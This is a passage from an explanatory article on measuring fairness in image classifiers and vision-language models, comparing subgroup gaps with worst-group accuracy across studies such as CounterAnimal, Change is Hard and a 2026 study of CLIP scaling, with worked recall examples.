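GapReg adds a penalty for differences between groups to the training loss. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise wavy hair, it narrowed the gap by making the model worse for both men and women. It did the same on HAM10000, a set of skin images, where the gap in AUC fell from 4.1 to 3.1 points while the worse group's AUC fell from 84.7 to 82.6. But on CelebA it raised the equalized odds score, where higher is better, from 81.9 to 93.9, and a developer who wants equal error rates within each class might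 accept the loss of accuracy.

RandAug and Mixup are general-purpose methods that alter or blend the training images. In the table, each widens the gap while helping both groups. Tan and colleagues classify RandAug as better for both groups on all seven test sets. They classify GapReg as worse for both groups on five and better for both on none. Yet RandAug widened the pooled gap on five of the seven datasets, in two cases by less than 0.1 points. In their abstract, they credit RandAug with consistent "parity gains", which fits the worse group's results better than it fits the gaps.

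A pooled gap can also be small because class gaps in opposite directions cancel. This probably happened on Waterbirds, where ordinary training gave a pooled gap of only 2.9 points but an equalized-odds score of 66.5. DFR, a method that retrains the network's final layer, had an equalized-odds score of 97.8.

Biased labels can hide a gap even within one class. Suppose 100 people in a subgroup have a disease, but only 80 have it in their medical records. A model trained on such records finds 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20. Its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is 72%. If another subgroup has complete records and a recall of 90%, the measured class gap is zero, but the true gap is 18 points. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, warn that nobody can detect such errors from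 the data alone, without knowing how the bias arose.

### The gap or the worst group as a target

The moral case for measuring gaps is that people with the same condition have an equal claim to a correct diagnosis. Raising accuracy by five points for everyone is an improvement, but it leaves any unfairness between them unchanged.

A gap can also show that a model is influenced by something irrelevant to the class. A photograph's background, for example, has no bearing on whether the animal in it is a dog. If a classifier recognises 99% of dogs on grass and 94% of equally clear dogs on sand, something about the background is affecting its answers. The worst-group accuracy of 94% would not reveal this on its own.

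Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it performs worst. A patient in that subgroup benefits when its accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. If another subgroup's accuracy falls instead, the patient gains nothing and worst-group accuracy does not rise.

A change that raises worst-group accuracy can also lower precision, which neither worst-group accuracy nor the class gap measures. The 2023 benchmark *Change is Hard* found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have higher accuracy on a dataset with equal groups, but lower worst-case precision. For example, a model that labels more chest X-rays "diseased" will find more of the sick patients in its weakest cell, but it will usually mislabel more healthy patients.

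The same benchmark partly tests the two targets. It compared rules for choosing which version of a model to keep when there are no subgroup labels. Averaged over six datasets, choosing the version with the highest accuracy in its worst class gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below the best available. The shortfall was 2.7 points when choosing the smallest difference in accuracy between classes, and 15 points when choosing the highest overall accuracy. Either target is therefore much better than overall accuracy. The advantage of worst-class accuracy over the difference is small compared with the variation between models, and the comparison concerns gaps between classes, not within them. One possible reason for the advantage is that a version that is equally poor on every class has a small difference between classes but a low worst-class accuracy.

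Reporting the gap within a class alongside the accuracy of that class's worst subgroup shows how the gap changed, because the best subgroup's accuracy is the sum of the two. If the gap narrows and the worst accuracy falls, the best must have fallen further, which is levelling down. If the gap widens and the worst accuracy rises, the best must have risen further, as in replacement B. With two subgroups of equal size, the average accuracy adds no information, because it equals the worst accuracy plus half the gap. With more subgroups, it shows whether those in the middle gained or lost.

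### CounterAnimal and the difficulty objection

CounterAnimal is a benchmark of wildlife photographs covering 45 animal classes from ImageNet. Its "common" set shows animals on typical backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and its "counter" set shows them on less common ones, such as polar bears on dirt. Models consistently do better on the common set, and the usual explanation is that they rely on the background. But the bears photographed on dirt may also be farther away, partly hidden or in unusual poses.

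Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested the explanation by removing the background. They used segmentation software to divide each photograph into objects, then placed each object on plain grey and enlarged it to fill the frame. CLIP classified the object most likely to be the animal. If the background were the only cause of the gap, it should have disappeared.

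The gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The researchers chose the object using the correct label, which nobody has in practice, but choosing it without the label gave a similar gap of 8.8 points. They conclude that the counter photographs may simply be harder, by about eight to ten points.

On these figures, the background accounts for at most 6.5 of the 15 points, or a little over 40%. The exact share is uncertain because cropping also makes the animals larger, which could have helped more in the counter set, but imperfect cut-outs may leave some background or remove part of the animal. With a different program to find the objects, the gap was still 12.7 points.

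They also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts a marked region to focus on. Marking the animal raised accuracy from 79.0% to 84.4% on one set and from 62.0% to 69.2% on the other, so the gap shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is a weaker test of the background's role, because the background is still part of AlphaCLIP's input.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined the errors themselves. Their method groups image patches into clusters, excludes each cluster in turn from CLIP's computation, and measures how much the match between the image and the predicted label weakens. This shows which regions supported the prediction. They then checked whether those regions lay mainly on the animal or the background.

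CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the common set and 46.6% of the counter set, a gap of 14.5 points. The researchers attribute 6.23% and 7.26%, respectively, to the background. These are probably percentages of the errors, since they also attribute 60.4% to confusion between similar classes, such as jaguars and cheetahs, and CLIP got less than 60.4% of all images wrong. If so, background errors make up 2.0% of the common images and 3.4% of the counter images, and account for only 1.4 points of the gap.

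That figure probably understates the background's role, because a background can also help a model reach the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a water ouzel that CLIP recognises from the surrounding water. Without the water, CLIP might mistake the bird for a similar species. The method would count this as confusion between similar classes, even though the missing background led to the error.

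Agarwal and colleagues also object that CounterAnimal splits its images by CLIP's accuracy. Choosing groups because a model does well on one and badly on the other creates part of the gap, much as clustering by a model's own predictions does.

Backgrounds can still matter. For their own benchmark, the same researchers took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object on 20 backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. It fell little or not at all for three classes, and by more than 50 points for three others. The edited images may be harder partly because they look artificial, but unlike CounterAnimal, this benchmark compares versions of the same object, so a difference between two backgrounds can't come from one set containing harder animals.

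### Scarce data and unreliable labels

A model may also do badly on a subgroup because the training data contains too few examples of it. A developer can test this by adding more. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned models on 11 versions of each dataset, raising one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps while keeping the total number of examples the same.

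The effect of a subgroup's share of the fine-tuning data varied widely. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether its fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data contained no images from that source. On some of the subgroups where the models initially did worst, performance barely improved as the subgroup's share grew.

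Inherent difficulty or unreliable labels in these subgroups would explain that result, but the result does not prove either. Alloula and colleagues propose another explanation. If the pretrained model represents the subgroups similarly within each class, what it learns from one carries over to the other, so extra examples from the weaker one add little. They prove a version of this for models in which only the final layer changes. Across their datasets, the distance between two subgroups' representations also correlated with how much the balance of the data mattered.

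When labels are unreliable, such as those for degenerative joint disease in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' X-rays, the model may be right where the label is wrong. Relabelling a sample of each subgroup would show how much of a gap comes from the labels. Training the model to match the existing labels more closely could narrow the measured gap without improving any diagnosis.

### When a good predictor still has a gap

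Pfohl and colleagues ask when performance should differ between subgroups even if the model is as good as possible. They consider a model that gives each person the true probability of the outcome, based on the information available. The table shows four ways subgroups can differ, with medical examples, and whether recall is still guaranteed to be equal in each case.

| Name | What differs between the subgroups | Example | Equal recall guaranteed? |
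|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of features, but not the risk that goes with them | One subgroup has more borderline scans | No |
| Outcome shift | The risk that goes with the same features | An unrecorded exposure raises one subgroup's risk | No |
| Label shift | How common the disease is, but not how it looks | The disease is more common in older people | Yes, if the model doesn't use subgroup membership |
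| Presentation shift | How the disease looks, but not how common it is | The disease causes different signs in men and women | No |

As an example of covariate shift, suppose that half of the people with clear scans have a 90% risk of disease and half have a 10% risk. Among people with borderline scans, half have a 60% risk and half have a 40% risk. The model predicts each risk exactly and labels people "diseased" when the risk is above 50%. It therefore detects 90% of the diseased people with clear scans and 60% of those with borderline scans.

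In subgroup 1, 80% of scans are clear, and in subgroup 2, 20% are. Half of each subgroup has the disease. The recalls are

subgroup 1: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

subgroup 2: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

The class gap is 18 points, although no model could make better use of the scans. By symmetry, the gap for healthy people is also 18 points. A developer could narrow both gaps by making the model worse on clear scans, but this levelling down would not help subgroup 2. Helping them requires better information, such as a sharper scan or a second test.

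Label shift is the one case in which the class gap should be zero. If the disease looks the same in everyone who has it, a model given only the scan finds the same share of diseased people in every subgroup, whether the model is good or bad. If the model is also given subgroup membership, the gap should no longer be zero. The same faint shadow is more likely to mean disease in a subgroup where the disease is common, so the best predictor will label more people there "diseased". Its recall in that subgroup will be higher for diseased people and lower for healthy people than in other subgroups.

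Dog breeds are a case of presentation shift, because a pug doesn't look like a greyhound. Equal recall across breeds would be a coincidence, so a gap between them is weak evidence that the model relies on a misleading cue. A gap between backgrounds is better evidence, but only if the dogs are equally easy to recognise against both backgrounds.

A developer who suspects that some variable V, such as scan quality, explains a difference can control for it. Pfohl and colleagues compute

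T(g) = performance in subgroup g − performance in the whole population, reweighted to have subgroup g's mix of V

In the example, if the subgroups are the same size, accuracy is 75% in the whole population and 66% in subgroup 2, a difference of 9 points. If the developer reweights the population so that 20% of scans are clear, the population's accuracy is also 66% and T is zero, so the mix of clear and borderline scans explains the whole difference. A class gap already controls for one variable, the true label.

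The researchers tried the method on census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. The recorded features explained much of the difference in performance when the model predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000, but generally not when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. In the insurance task, adding race and ethnicity to the model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly all groups.

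Controlling for a variable can also hide a model's poor performance. If the training data contained few borderline scans, a model might detect only 50% of the diseased people with such scans, when 60% is possible. T would still be zero, because the model does equally badly on borderline scans in both subgroups. Explaining a gap also doesn't justify it. If subgroup 2 has more borderline scans because its hospitals have older machines, scan quality explains the gap, but the model still misses a larger share of the diseased people in subgroup 2.

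### What the 2023 benchmark found

*Change is Hard* compared 20 training methods, including ordinary training, on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and trained over 10,000 models. Its main measure was worst-group accuracy. The researchers sorted the datasets by their dominant problem, and in their main results the methods had no subgroup labels.

The methods consistently helped when a misleading feature correlated with the class or when some classes were rare. They helped little when some attributes were rare, and not at all on average when the test set contained attributes absent from the training data. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, DFR raised worst-group accuracy to 75.8%, from 41.7% with ordinary training. On Living17, where the test set contains kinds of animal absent from the training data, the best method raised it only from 27.7% to 33.1%.

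Those results are now mainly of historical interest, but they fit later evidence that gaps have different causes and need different fixes. In 2026, Tan and colleagues also noticed that many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, where the problem is a misleading background, but that such gains were harder to get on datasets that compare groups of people.

### Accuracy and gaps in vision-language models

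Tan and colleagues also tested 12 open large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The models came from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and were released in 2024 and 2025, so newer systems may behave differently. The researchers gave them no further training and asked, for example, whether a person's hair was wavy. The table shows results for the largest tested version of each family on two datasets. On Facet, the models say whether a person's face is visible, and the pooled gap is between men and women. On Waterbirds, the pooled gap is between backgrounds.

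| Model | Facet: accuracy | Facet: pooled gap | Waterbirds: accuracy | Waterbirds: pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 68.4% | 6.0 points | 92.4% | 2.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67.5% | 3.8 points | 88.6% | 5.8 points |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 58.1% | 0.7 points | 87.0% | 11.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.8% | 1.4 points | 90.8% | 3.6 points |

On Waterbirds, more accurate models have smaller gaps, but on Facet, the two more accurate models have the larger gaps. LLaVA's gap on Facet is about an eighth the size of Qwen's, yet Qwen is more accurate for both men and women. For the sex on which each model does worse, accuracy is 63.8% for Qwen and 58.0% for LLaVA.

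The paper also gives each model's average results over five datasets. Across the 12 models, the correlation between accuracy and the pooled gap, calculated from these averages, is only about −0.3. The correlation between accuracy and the worse group's accuracy is about 0.94, though it is bound to be high because each group makes up a large part of the average. Average accuracy is still a good guide to how well these models perform on the worse of two large groups, but not to the gap between them.

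Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. From the smallest LLaVA model to the largest, average accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.8%, while the gap widened from 3.9 to 7.3 points. In the Gemma family, the gap fell from 10.5 points in the smallest model to 2.1 in the middle one, then rose to 3.2 in the largest.

In a much larger study of scale, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (July 2026), Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos tested 194 public CLIP-type models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. They reported worst-group accuracy over cells, but no gaps. CelebA has four cells, formed by hair colour and gender. UrbanCars has eight, formed by the type of car, the background and another object in the scene. Its classes are urban and country cars, and a hard example is a country car on a city street beside a traffic light.

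The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 when two quantities rank the models in the same order and 0 when the two rankings have no consistent relation.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were usually more accurate on ImageNet, but size had almost no relation to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Average accuracy on ImageNet also predicted it poorly. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2%.

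Larger models often differ from smaller ones in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Scaling up raised ImageNet accuracy by an average of 2.6 points, but lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 26 comparisons come from only 11 sets of models and overlap, with every pair of sizes in a set compared. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. A calculation from the published results shows that the average fall comes entirely from the SigLIP and SigLIP2 families, which lost about 15 points per comparison, while the other models gained about 1.5. The results support the claim in the paper's title that scaling is not enough, but they don't show that scaling generally does harm.

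The researchers argue that carefully filtered training data matters more. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% in the worst cell of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The researchers attribute the difference to filtering alone, but the models trained on the two datasets also differ in design. In the same paper, though, models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, which is also filtered, averaged only 49.7%, and models trained on the filtered and unfiltered versions of another dataset, each with about a billion examples, both averaged 62.0%.

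In the study's UrbanCars results, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the other object both matched the type of car, and 0.16 when neither did. If accuracy rises with size mainly where the surroundings help, the gap between easy and hard cells will tend to widen as models grow. But a correlation doesn't show how many points accuracy rises, so confirming this would require the accuracy of every cell. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was almost the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54.
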